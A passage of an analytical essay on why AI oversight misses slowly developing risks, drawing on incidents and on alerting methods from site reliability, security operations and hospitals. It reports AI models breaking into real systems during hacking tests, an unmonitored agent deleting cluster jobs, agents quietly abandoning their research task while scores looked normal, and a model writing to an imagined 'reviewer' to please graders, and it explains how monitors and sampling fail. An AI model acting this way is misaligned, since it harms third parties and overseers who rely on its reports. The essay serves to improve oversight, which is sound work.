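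Both failures lasted a long time because people usually learn of a problem from an alert, and these faults removed the alerts. The failures don't show that anyone was distracted, since an overseer who ignored every acute incident and studied trends all day would also have seen no sign of a problem.

### Break-ins during safety tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organizations during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic runs these tests on practice targets in closed environments, and in some of them the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew.

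Anthropic discovered these incidents only because OpenAI disclosed, on July 21, 2026, that its own models had left a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and began to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It had identified the three incidents by July 24. The earliest had gone unnoticed since April. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the break-ins either.

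Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests in real time. For most, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it ran automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterward. The three incidents involved only six of the 141,006 runs, and sampling works poorly for events that rare. A random sample of 1 percent would have had a 6 percent chance of including at least one of the six, and a sample of 10 percent would have had a 47 percent chance. Even then, a person or program would still have had to recognize what had happened.

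The full review missed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic (2026) reported in a later assessment of the incidents that staff found it in August, in a set of runs the first search had overlooked, while they were gathering transcripts for outside investigators. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with possible signs of internet access, which one person would need about 77 working years to review at one minute each. Claude reviewed them and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

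Anthropic also revised its explanation in the assessment. In July, it had said that the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise. It now thinks they were too ready to dismiss considerable evidence that the systems were real.

All four break-ins were acute incidents with a clear time and victim, yet Anthropic noticed none of them until it searched its old transcripts, by which time at least two had gone undetected for months. These cases fit poorly with the claim that live data draws too much attention to such events, because the problem here was too little live data. Anthropic says that real-time monitoring of the test logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Its new live monitors reliably caught the same kinds of behavior when it later tested them.

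### Gradual losses

Gradual loss of quality can be harder to find than a break-in. In September 2025, Anthropic published a postmortem on three infrastructure bugs that had been making some of Claude's answers worse since early August. One bug, which sent requests to the wrong type of server, at first affected 0.8 percent of one model's requests. After a routine change in how the company distributed traffic, that share reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on August 31.

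The company's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Some users complained from early August, but staff couldn't at first distinguish the complaints from the usual variation. Staff began to investigate late in the month, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent.

Invented complaint rates show why the early signal was so weak. Suppose users complain about 5 percent of normal answers and 25 percent of damaged ones. If 0.8 percent of answers were damaged, the overall complaint rate would rise only from 5 to 5.16 percent. If 16 percent were damaged, it would reach 8.2 percent, which anyone watching the chart would see.

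*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report, describes a smaller case in which a group of Claude agents doing safety research shared a notebook. Researchers followed their progress mainly through automated scores and summaries. One agent became uneasy about the task, decided to stop looking for new techniques, and recorded this in the notebook. Others did the same, but the scores still looked normal. Three days later, someone noticed that progress was slower than expected and read the notebook.

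The commentary argues that the researchers' attention had stayed on the high-level scores. That is plausible, and because anyone on the team could have opened the notebook earlier, this case is one of the closest matches to the claim that dashboards shape what overseers watch. But the commentary is an interpretation of the company's account and isn't based on observing the researchers. Someone also did notice a slow decline within three days, without an alert.

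### A number just below the threshold

The speed of AI research can also change gradually. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling in the pace of progress as an early warning if AI's contribution to research causes it. In August 2026, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two.

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read a private version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than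 two."

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low. It also found that the models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold.

METR made its own estimate over 11 weeks, using internal performance data, staffing figures, employee surveys and about 15 interviews, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Outsiders can't check most of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment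 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Given such a wide range, the difference between 1.97 and 2 means almost nothing. Anthropic's staff had measured, noticed and discussed the change, but the sentence in the August report gave only which side of an exact threshold their rough estimate fell on, without conveying the uncertainty to the public. The sentence did match the company's central estimate, and precise measurement was difficult because the company's clearest tests had reached their ceiling. The case still shows that staff can measure, notice and discuss a slow risk, and the risk can then seem much less serious when someone reports it.

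### Warnings that people saw

Anthropic trains its models partly in practice environments, which set tasks and reward success. Some environments have flaws that let a model get the reward without doing the task. The company has found that these flaws contribute disproportionately to later misbehavior. Automated reviews flag suspicious environments, and a person then judges each flag.

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing new training environments faster than it could check them or fix their problems. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed accurate flags as false positives, so models kept training in flawed environments. In April, the company stopped all changes to its environments for about a month. During that month, it flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems, including broken tasks, and restored them only after repairs.

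Anthropic's reviewers dismissed some correct flags, which looks much like what happens in security operations centers with overloaded queues. The harm was gradual because a model's habits build up over a training run. Anthropic doesn't report how many correct flags were dismissed or whether a heavy workload was the reason, and reviewers with plenty of time might have made the same mistakes. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

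Anthropic staff also review about 50 records a week of what AI agents do inside the company, after automated monitors select the most concerning ones. According to thezvi's summary of the August report, the second stage of this filtering cuts false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the real problems. Nobody could keep up with the records without a filter, but one that selects the most alarming individual records is unlikely to show reviewers a small change spread across thousands of ordinary ones.

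OpenAI missed a different kind of warning, one about an acute incident. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, cited OpenAI's report on the incident in a September letter to Anthropic about the break-ins. By his account, OpenAI acknowledged that in late May an internal team had seen its models communicating without authorization, but that nobody had escalated its significance. The company disclosed the incident almost two months later. The case shows that people can also fail to escalate urgent warnings, but not that they are more likely to miss warnings about slower problems.

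### Problems that people caught quickly

Live monitoring sometimes works well. In one of the test incidents, a Claude model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software comes. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, though 15 real systems had already installed it. Anthropic's staff, by contrast, learned of the attack only from their review in July. PyPI's response was automated, so it did not depend on where people were looking.

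A company can respond quickly to a problem it detected late. In April 2026, Anthropic received an outside tip that a few contractors were using models without permission. The Next Web reports that the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the unauthorized access had been possible for several weeks. A dashboard that measured only the time from report to response would have left out those weeks and shown an excellent result.

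People have also caught slow problems early. In February 2026, Anthropic's staff noticed that a model in training had begun writing notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned, and recognized this as a sign that it was learning to please its graders instead of doing its tasks. They discarded three days of training, went back to an earlier version and changed the environments. The sign was a strange phrase that a person could recognize without waiting for a trend.

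### Sorting the cases by cause

The failures have three main causes. In some, nothing measured the problem as it happened. In others, a monitor had silently stopped working. In the rest, people saw a warning but gave more weight to something else. The table shows at which of the six steps from measuring to reporting each warning was lost.

| Cause | Case | Step where the warning was lost | Time until discovery or action |
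|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing measured it | Break-ins during hacking tests | Measuring | About 3 months for the April incident, 7 for the January one |
| Nothing measured it | Claude's loss of quality in 2025 | Measuring, then noticing | About 3 weeks |
| Nothing measured it | Agents that stopped seeking new techniques | Measuring | 3 days |
| Monitor silently off | Biological-risk classifiers | Alerting | 11 months |
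| Monitor silently off | Training-data filters | Alerting | Several model generations |
| Signal visible and outweighed | GPT-4o update | Prioritizing | 2 days after launch |
| Signal visible and outweighed | Flawed training environments | Prioritizing | Unknown |
| Signal visible and outweighed | OpenAI's warning in late May | Reporting | Almost 2 months |

A few cases have more than one cause. The GPT-4o update also belongs partly in the first group, because OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. The August statement about research speed fits none of the three groups. Anthropic measured and reported the change, but in a way that hid how close it was to the threshold.

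Only the three cases in which people saw a signal and set it aside directly support a claim about attention. Of these, only the GPT-4o decision clearly involved weighing something easy to count against something harder to count. The people who made that decision were reading test results before a launch, not watching a live dashboard. The public records therefore contain no clear case in which a live dashboard distracted an overseer from a slow risk that they would otherwise have caught.

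Such a case would also be unlikely to appear in these records. Companies usually write a postmortem after an event, and no event occurs when an overseer never opens a trend panel. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its own safeguards, so other companies' lack of similar accounts is not evidence that they have fewer problems.

The records offer stronger evidence about stored telemetry. Anthropic could search 133 million exchanges for misuse and later 481 million transcripts for break-ins because it had kept them. In another incident, an agent that nobody was monitoring deleted many jobs on one of the company's computing clusters. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* explains that staff could not determine the agent's exact intent because the logs of its actions were missing.

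## Changing the alarms and the screen

Anthropic went eleven months without noticing that its biological-risk classifiers were off on one set of platforms. A company can guard against this by regularly sending each monitor a test input that it should flag. Detecting gradual changes takes other methods, such as alarms that use data from a longer period and charts that show a fixed baseline.

### Test signals for a silent monitor

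A test signal is a fake event that a monitor should detect. A program sends it on a schedule, waits for the alert, and notifies a person if none arrives. *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running reliable services, recommends a similar method for services with few users. Engineers send artificial requests to find faults before many real users run into them.

Suppose the company behind the invented chatbot sends one test message an hour through each of its platforms that looks like a request for help with a weapon. The classifier catches 95 percent of such messages, and three misses in a row trigger an alert. If someone turns the classifier off, staff will know within about three hours. If it is working and the misses are independent, false alerts will occur only about once a year.

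A test signal checks only the route it travels. Anthropic had not thought of its human feedback platforms as a source of risk, so it might not have sent test signals there either. Google warns that engineers can imitate only a small share of what users do in a complex service. If a fault affects real users but not the test requests, the successful test requests can hide the real failures unless the two are counted separately.

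A company could similarly test its response to slow risks by adding an invented trend to a copy of its telemetry, such as 2 percent more troubled users every week. It could then record whether an alarm goes off and whether an overseer reports the trend. This would resemble the hospital study in which researchers slipped known cancers into radiologists' ordinary work, and it would give overseers feedback that slow risks rarely provide.

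### Alerts on several time windows

Even when a monitor works, its alarm rule can miss gradual change. Google's engineers address this by running several alarms on the same measure, each covering a different length of time.

They start with an error budget, which is the number of failures they will accept over a period. If 99.9 percent of requests must succeed over 30 days, the budget is 0.1 percent of that period's requests. The burn rate measures how fast failures use up the budget:

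burn rate = observed failure rate / allowed failure rate

The budget lasts 30 days at a burn rate of 1 and about two days at 14.4. Thirty days contain 720 hours, so an hour at 14.4 uses 14.4/720 of the budget, or 2 percent. Google recommends a page for this, which is an alert that calls an engineer immediately, even at night. Three days at a burn rate of 1 use 10 percent of the budget. This is less urgent, so it produces a ticket, a task for the next working day.

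The method can also cover the quality of a chatbot's replies. Suppose clinicians decide that at most 1 percent of the invented chatbot's replies to users with personal troubles may encourage unhealthy reliance, and a classifier estimates the actual share. Google's recommended settings would then give these alarms:

| Window | Burn rate | Budget used | Share of bad replies that sets it off | Response |
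|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 14.4 | 2% | 14.4% | Page |
| 6 hours | 6 | 5% | 6% | Page |
| 1 day | 3 | 10% | 3% | Ticket |
| 3 days | 1 | 10% | 1% | Ticket |

Each alarm also checks a window one twelfth as long as its main one, so it stops soon after the problem ends. Splunk's *Burn rate alerts* describes the same method in a commercial monitoring product.

If a faulty release raised the share of bad replies to 20 percent, the system would page someone within an hour. If the share instead started at 0.5 percent and rose by 0.05 percentage points a week, the system wouldn't page anyone, but it would open a ticket after a little more than ten weeks. The error budget detects this slow rise because the allowed rate, like a fixed baseline, doesn't change with the data.

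A single window would not work as well. Google's engineers give the example of a one-hour alarm set at a burn rate of 36. A service could run at a burn rate of 35 and use its whole monthly budget in less than 21 hours without setting it off. A ten-minute alarm set at the allowed rate is too sensitive, and could go off 144 times a day in a service that still met its target.

The method depends on the allowance. If the share of bad replies rose from 0.1 to 0.9 percent, users would receive nine times as many, but the system would not open a ticket. A CUSUM alarm with a baseline of 0.1 percent could catch that rise. A loose allowance also disables the urgent alarm. If the company allowed 10 percent of replies to be bad, a chatbot that gave only bad replies would have a burn rate of 10, too low for the one-hour page. Google's engineers note that changing a reliability target is partly a product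 decision. For emotional reliance, the company would be deciding how much harm to accept, and it would have a commercial interest in that decision.

Small samples are also a problem. If a service gets ten requests an hour and has a 99.9 percent success target, a single failure is almost 14 percent of the failures allowed in a month. A company that relied on clinicians to label 240 replies a day would have the same amount of data, so it would need to allow more failures or measure over longer periods.

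Google bases its advice on arithmetic and its own experience, not on a trial. The arithmetic shows that the three-day alarm will produce a ticket, but not whether anyone will act on the ticket.

### Adding up weak signals

An error budget covers the whole service, so it can't show whether the same people receive the bad replies month after month. Risk-based alerting, a method from security operations centers, adds up signals for each user or machine. The software gives every alert a risk score and notifies an analyst only when the total for one user or machine is high enough. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outbound traffic might each be harmless, but all three on the same computer within a day could mean that malware is stealing data.

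On the chatbot, one user might send a single message that suggests attachment, after a bad day, while another sends one every third day. Over a one-day window, neither would ever have more than one point. Over 30 days, the first would have one point and the second ten.

Companies that adopted risk-based alerting have reported large benefits, including one whose false positive rate fell from 78 to 48 percent. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) published the first systematic evaluation, *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* They ranked alerts by risk instead of setting a threshold, so analysts could start at the top and work down until they ran out of time. They tested five hypotheses about which alerts are most likely to be real, using eight sets of alerts that included attacks and harmless activity.

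Their main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen real alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. Suppose the ranking of five alerts, from top to bottom, is real, false, real, false, false. They form six pairs of one real and one false alert. The first real alert outranks all three false ones and the second outranks two, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores 0.5 on average.

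| An alert is more likely to be real if... | Mean AUROC, best window |
|---|---|
| its rule has a high severity level | 0.72 (no window) |
| many alerts affect the same machine at about the same time | 0.81 (1 minute) |
| several different rules fire for the same machine | 0.87 (1 hour) |
| alerts of its type are rare | 0.48 (1 day) |
| alerts of its type follow no regular schedule | 0.57 (1 day) |
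| All five combined | 0.92 |

Uetz and colleagues calculated the combined score for each dataset using weights they had tuned on the other seven. In one dataset, 44 of 9,186 alerts were real. The top tenth of the combined ranking contained 43 of them, compared with about 29 in the top tenth by severity. Within the combined top tenth, an analyst would still have to read about 21 alerts for each real one.

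The tests are weak evidence about slow threats. The longest window was one day, and the tests didn't include a one-week window because most of the datasets were shorter than that. Four of the eight datasets covered less than two hours, and the longest covered 27 days. Practitioners already use rules that add up risk over 7 or 30 days, but the tests didn't include windows that long.

The 27-day dataset contains a simulated attack that took place over eight days. Ranking by the variety of rules that fired had an AUROC of 0.49 with a one-minute window, 0.92 with an hour and 0.99 with a day. Longer windows may therefore help reveal slower attacks, though the evidence comes from only one attack in one simulated network.

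The best results also required a delay, because the windows extended both before and after each alert. With a one-day window, the software would have to wait 12 hours to rank an alert. When the researchers used only earlier alerts, the combined score fell to 0.75. That drop is serious for a SOC that needs to stop an intruder, but waiting half a day matters little for a harm that builds up over months.

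Risk-based alerting needs little computing power. One processor thread on a desktop computer handled 413 alerts a second, or almost 36 million a day. For a chatbot, the bigger problem would be privacy, because the company would have to link each person's conversations over weeks and keep a running score of their emotional state. Sharma and colleagues limited their study of Claude to single transcripts to protect users.

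An attacker who knows the length of the window can spread an attack over a longer period, although Uetz and colleagues point out that a single step often sets off several rules at once. Chatbot users have no reason to hide this way. But the method can't add up signs that no rule detects, and it would miss a small change across a million users if no individual's total rose very far. The researchers also didn't test it with analysts, who might distrust the ranking and read the low-priority alerts anyway.

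### Screens with a fixed reference

Every alarm described so far requires someone to decide in advance what to look for. Ecological interface design is a way of building displays that help people notice problems nobody anticipated. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen introduced it for industrial control rooms around 1989. *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* (Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek, 2014) reviews concerns and misconceptions about the approach.

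Designers of an ecological display first work out the goals and physical laws that govern a system, then draw its readings so that a person can see when they become inconsistent with each other. In a power plant, for example, the water entering a closed section of pipe should match the water leaving it. A conventional screen might show the two flows as separate numbers on a diagram of the plant. An ecological display could show them as two bars that should be level, so a leak would make the bars uneven before either flow reached its alarm limit.

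Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, tested such displays with six licensed crews in a realistic simulator of a nuclear plant. Each crew worked through six scenarios with three kinds of display. Plant procedures covered the faults in only three of the scenarios. An expert scored what the operators did before and after the first alarm.

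After adjusting for workload, the researchers found that the ecological displays gave a marked advantage in scenarios that no procedure covered, during the period before the first alarm. In the other conditions, the differences between displays were negligible. This is encouraging because slow risks also tend to develop before any alarm and without a procedure. But six crews are a small sample, and the period before the alarm lasted only 5 to 10 minutes.

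A chatbot also lacks the physical laws that make these displays work. In their review *Ecological Interface Design*, Bennett and Flach (2019) found that the approach had been remarkably successful in settings where such laws apply, such as process control, but that researchers had largely ignored settings driven by people's intentions. An overseer could plot two measures that normally rise and fall together, such as late-night use and messages about personal troubles, but users might change that pattern for harmless reasons.

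A control chart is a simpler display that doesn't depend on a physical law. It plots one measure over a long period, with a line for the average and limits showing how much variation to expect from chance. Hospitals use control charts to track infections, falls and deaths, and the evidence for them is unusually strong. *Cluster randomised evaluation of a training intervention* (Schmidtke, Kudrna and colleagues, 2024) cites two randomized trials in which the charts reduced harm to patients, one by preventing infections and the other by preventing surgical complications.

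*Training and education provided to local change champions within implementation trials* gives figures for a trial that introduced control charts for surgery over two years. The share of patients who died or had another major adverse event within 30 days fell by 0.9 percentage points more in hospitals that used the charts (95 percent interval 0.4 to 1.4). This is the strongest evidence for any display in this section because it comes from real work over a long period and measures harm instead of detection. But a surgical team can see each death or complication, while an overseer may have no comparable record of harm to a chatbot's users. The hospitals also had support in using the charts, so the display alone may not explain the improvement.

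People can read a chart correctly and still not know how to respond. *The use of control charts by laypeople and hospital decision-makers* (Schmidtke, Watson and Vlaev, 2017) reports an experiment in which participants identified unusual results more accurately with control charts than without them. They had more trouble using this information to decide whether to investigate.

Organizations may also be slow to adopt control charts. *Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions* reports that only 72 of 589 charts in a sample of English hospital boards' papers were control charts. In the later randomized trial by Schmidtke and colleagues, the share of control charts rose by about 30 percentage points whether or not a hospital had received training, perhaps because their use was already spreading.

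*Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* (Cordier, Prieur and colleagues, 2024) describes a related display for surgeons that keeps a running total of the difference between observed and expected outcomes. "Risk-adjusted" means the expected number accounts for how ill the patients were. Surgeons can read the basic version without statistical training.

An AI company could adjust for growth in the same way. Suppose it expects 1 percent of the chatbot's current users to bring it their personal troubles on a given day. If the number of users stays at ten million and this group grows by 2 percent a week, the group will exceed the expected 100,000 by 2,000 after one week. Adding up the excess at the end of each week gives about 20,000 after four weeks and 168,000 after twelve, a rise that would be easy to see on a chart. If the group grew only because the chatbot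 had more users, the expected number would grow too, and the line would stay flat.

### Limits on the number of alarms

Overseers would have more time for such charts if fewer alerts reached them. Oil refineries and chemical plants have dealt with too many alarms for decades, and their industry standards suggest limits. According to the standards described in the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, an operator can manage at most 12 new alarms an hour over the long term. Much of the support for that figure comes from the practical experience of companies that helped write the standards. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* gives a separate limit of fewer than ten in any ten minutes.

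An industry group asked Louisiana State University to test these limits. Control Global's *How to Build a Better Operator* reports that students handled up to 10 alarms in 10 minutes with no drop in performance, but alarms began to queue at 20. In hour-long sessions, the queues didn't grow much until the rate reached 30 in 10 minutes. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, a study of pipeline control rooms, recommends at most one alarm a minute and a display that groups alarms by category instead of listing them by time.

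One alarm a minute is five times the long-term limit in the standards. But the experiments measured how quickly and accurately people handled alarms, not whether they had time for anything else.

The invented chatbot's queue of nine alerts an hour would meet the industrial limit, but at ten minutes per alert it would create 90 minutes of work every hour, more than one person can handle. A plant operator can sometimes answer an alarm by closing a valve, while an AI overseer may have to read a long conversation. AI companies would do better to limit the minutes of work that alerts create than the number of alerts. To keep half of each hour free, the chatbot's overseer could take only three alerts an hour, a third of the current number.

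A company also has to decide which alerts to remove. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* notes that meeting one common standard may require a tenfold cut in alarms, and that plants struggle to make such cuts while keeping operators aware of what is happening. Stanton reviewed published attempts to reduce alarms in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* and concluded that they had been less successful than expected, apparently because they deprived operators of information.

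If an AI company removed its least severe alerts, it would probably lose signs of risks that develop slowly first. It could instead keep those alerts out of the live queue but count them in each user's risk score or show them in a long-term chart.

### Adding to a crowded screen

Adding a panel for slow risks could make the overseer's job harder, because it would crowd the screen further. The panel would also need a way to measure those risks, which may not exist.

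The crowding is easier to solve. A long-term alarm doesn't need a panel, because it can stay off the screen until it produces a ticket. Uetz and colleagues suggest adding the risk score as a column to the existing alert table, so analysts can sort by either time or risk. The English hospitals' training program summarized each control chart as a small icon showing whether a measure was getting better, getting worse or not changing significantly. One sample screen fits eight charts into the space of a short table.

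Icons also hide detail. In the 2026 study of interfaces for checking AI agents, green check marks may have made people more confident in wrong answers. A slow-risk icon could create similar false confidence if it showed "no significant change" for a measure that had stopped updating or had never captured the harm. Showing the date of the last successful test signal beside each icon would help overseers notice a measure that had stopped updating, but not one that had never captured the harm.

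Finding a good measure is harder, especially for people's skill at checking AI output. A company might track how often employees accept the AI's answers without changes, but a rising rate could mean either that employees have stopped checking or that the AI has improved. To find out which, the company would have to plant errors and see whether employees catch them.

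## Changing schedules, staffing and authority

Long-term charts and tickets are useful only if people look at the charts and have time to work on the tickets. Companies can therefore also change when people review trends, who reviews them and what evidence can stop a launch.

### Reviews on a schedule

*Keeping an Eye on AI* says that monitoring can be continuous, scheduled or conditional on some other event. A risk that develops slowly may never produce the event that triggers a conditional review, whereas a scheduled review takes place even if nothing has happened.

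The paper's clinical example is an AI tool that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. A radiologist checks the tool's findings, notices a missed bleed or a false alarm, and corrects that patient's report. A clinical safety officer looks at summaries of many cases for emerging patterns, which the radiologist usually can't see. If the officer finds one, a governance committee can limit the tool to certain groups of patients, or the clinical lead can suspend it for the affected conditions and report the problem to the vendor.

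For example, suppose a hospital scans four patients with bleeding every day, and an update raises the share that the tool misses from 5 to 8 percent. If ten radiologists divide the work equally, each one used to see a miss about every 50 days and now sees one about every 31 days. Nobody is likely to notice that change. A monthly review would show about ten misses instead of six, but even at the old rate, chance would produce ten or more in roughly one month out of 12. A three-month review would show 29 instead of 18, and chance would produce that many only about 1 percent of the time at the old rate. The officer could meet monthly and review the past three months each time, which would catch large changes early and still catch smaller ones eventually.

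The framework's developers also turned it into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling in the template revealed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The exercise tested whether the template was practical, not whether scheduled reviews catch more harm.

Scheduled reviews have a mixed record. The trial in which control charts reduced surgical complications is encouraging, but it tested a chart and support for using it, not a schedule alone. TikTok's yearly assessments and Anthropic's February 2026 risk report both missed problems because nobody had thought to include them.

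People also have to read the results. Kojm (2015) describes this problem in *Change and Continuity*. From 2009 to 2014 he chaired the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies. The average length of its main reports had grown from 36 pages in 2006 to 68 in 2009, and he concluded that senior policymakers would not read them. He limited the reports to 20 pages of analysis and three of key judgments.

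### Separate teams for slow risks

If the people who clear alerts also review trends, they may skip the review in a busy week. One solution is to assign slow-developing risks to a separate team. US intelligence agencies tried something similar for strategic warning over several decades.

For many years US intelligence agencies had a National Intelligence Officer for Warning, a senior official who coordinated warning across them. In 1992, with the Cold War over, the Director of Central Intelligence asked a task force whether the system still made sense. The task force's report, *Improving Intelligence Warning* (1992), drew on 47 expert witnesses. Officials who used the warning officer's work often praised it as insightful and ahead of emerging threats. But the task force called the post "a token approach," because the agencies had never built a full warning program around it. It also observed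 that no earlier bureaucratic solution had worked for long.

The post still existed in 2003, when Davis proposed a larger role for it. The government later eliminated it, and no official explanation seems to be public. Gentry and Gordon, in *Strategic Warning Intelligence* (2019), count its loss among the causes of a decline in warning, along with too much emphasis on current analysis and less specialized training. They say the agencies have since relied on the principle that "every analyst is a warning analyst." That can't be the whole explanation, because the CIA had already adopted the principle while the post existed.

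Pherson, a former manager of analysts, ran a unit that watched 26 countries for political instability. By his account it never missed a call, but its stakeholders abolished it because they saw no need for a separate warning department. Success may have made the unit look unnecessary, although he doesn't say how many false warnings it gave.

The case for separation, as Proctor (2024) argues in *The Warning Renaissance*, is that ordinary teams are unlikely to resist the pressures that favor daily reports. A former chair of the National Intelligence Council, quoted by University Press Audiobooks, wrote that if every analyst is a warning analyst, then "nobody is a warning analyst." The DCI Task Force found that warning analysts reasoned much as other analysts did. They were more likely to identify threats because they set out to look for them.

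Separate teams can also become isolated. The task force concluded that the National Warning Staff, which supported the warning officer, was not in a position to play a major role. It called for better personal communication with the agencies and for the staff to work in the same place as the officer. Davis preferred to leave most warning work in regular units, where analysts have expert colleagues, useful databases and contacts among policymakers. A specialized office would issue independent warnings and give analysts a temporary base away from the pressures of their home units.

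Gentry and Gordon propose a small unit of senior analysts that can bypass the usual process for agreeing on a text. In the review *Does Strategic Warning Intelligence Matter?*, Manosevitz objects that they don't address the risks of groupthink, confirmation bias and selective use of evidence. According to Shackelford's review of *Strategic Warning Intelligence*, Gentry and Gordon also think a hybrid of specialists and regular units can work. Proctor is less optimistic about hybrids. He expects them to cause disputes over responsibilities and to need more authority and access to executives than they are likely to get.

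Kojm's experience suggests that an organization can protect long-term work without a separate team. Between 2010 and 2014, the council's output doubled while its staff shrank by 6 percent. Short reports came to dominate, but the number of major estimates also rose, to 50 percent above its 2010 level. He credits new managers who took over administrative work, which left senior analysts more time for analysis. But he was describing his own organization, and the council itself proposed only a few of its major reports each year, so even with more long-term analysis it could still have missed a risk that nobody had asked about.

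All of this evidence comes from experience and judgment. Several of the strongest advocates of warning staffs have worked in warning or taught it. No study compares similar agencies with and without a separate warning staff.

An AI company could try Davis's compromise. If it had ten overseers, it could take two off the alert queue for three months at a time. Those two would keep their desks among the others, so they would still hear what is going on, and would report to an executive who can change the product. The other eight would each handle 25 percent more alerts, so the company would need to reduce the queue or hire people. Davis also wanted policymakers to help choose the topics and indicators, since they would be more likely to act on a warning that reflected their own thinking. Executives given that role at an AI company might leave out slow risks that are good for revenue.

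### Reading conversations at random

Even a dedicated team may look only at what the company already measures. Reviewers can avoid this by reading a random sample of conversations instead of those selected by an alert or classifier. Random sampling also prevents them from choosing the conversations that interest them, as the university tutors did when they reviewed logs.

Suppose a behavior appears in a share p of conversations. The chance that a random sample of n conversations contains none of it is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95 percent chance of including at least one case, a company needs

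(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a behavior in 0.1 percent of conversations, n is 2,995. Dividing 3 by the share gives a close estimate, here 3,000. The total number of conversations hardly matters, so the same sample size works for a service with a million conversations a week or 300 million.

Readers may miss a case even when it is in their sample. Radiologists in the hospital study missed 30 percent of the rare cancers. If readers missed the same share of cases, they would have to read about 4,300 conversations for a 95 percent chance of noticing one. Unlike the radiologists, they might not know what they were looking for, so the number could be much higher.

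Following a trend also takes more reading than finding a first case. If the behavior doubled from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, a sample of 3,000 would contain about six cases instead of three. But even if the rate had stayed at 0.1 percent, about one sample in 12 would contain six or more. Combining four monthly samples would give about 24 cases instead of 12, and an unchanged rate would almost never produce that many. Random reading is therefore best for discovering a problem. Once people can describe the problem, a classifier can count cases with less effort.

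At five minutes each, 3,000 conversations would take one person 250 hours to read, or about six weeks of full-time work. A company with ten million users could easily afford that every month. A hospital or bank with a small chatbot might find it expensive, but it could read fewer conversations and accept finding only more common problems.

Privacy is a harder problem. Someone who confides in a chatbot about an illness or a marriage may not expect an employee to read it. Removing names helps, but the details of a story can still identify a person. The company could ask users for permission, though the people who agree may differ from those who refuse. An AI model could read the conversations and pass on summaries, but employees would then see only what the model included.

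Emotional reliance makes this worse because a single conversation may look harmless. If 0.15 percent of users show signs of attachment, a company would need to sample about 2,000 users to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. Reading ten conversations from each would mean reading 20,000 conversations, and the readers would learn far more about each person than they would from one. A company might reasonably do this only with volunteers, though they wouldn't be a random sample.

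### Authority for evidence without a number

When readers find something worrying that they can't yet measure, someone has to decide whether it counts. After an update made GPT-4o flattering, OpenAI committed in May 2025 to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, and to acting on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even if A/B tests looked good. Until then, it had used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to block launches. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and give direct feedback.

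No public record seems to show that OpenAI has blocked a launch because of testers' doubts. This is only weak evidence that it never has, since a company has no obvious reason to announce such a delay. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how often testers objected, how often it delayed a launch as a result, and how the disputed models turned out.

In the closest known example, Anthropic staff discarded three days of training because of a model's notes to an imaginary reviewer. But losing three days of training was probably a much smaller loss than delaying a launch would be, and the staff could point to the exact words that worried them.

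A strict veto could block many good updates. In the earlier illustration, where one update in 20 is bad, OpenAI would stop about 33 of every 100 updates if testers' unease always blocked a launch. Only four of those would be bad, and one bad update would still get through. A short pause would be less disruptive. Testers could use it to write down what seemed wrong, and other staff could then design a test for it.

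Overseers could also have a right to be heard, even if they can't block anything. The DCI Task Force recommended letting the warning officer add a separate assessment when the agencies' joint assessment seemed incomplete or misleading. An AI company could attach an overseer's objection to the launch report and require executives to answer it in writing. Without some such power, overseers may be responsible for preventing harm but unable to do so. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that this can create an illusion of human control.

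### The injury rate at Texas City

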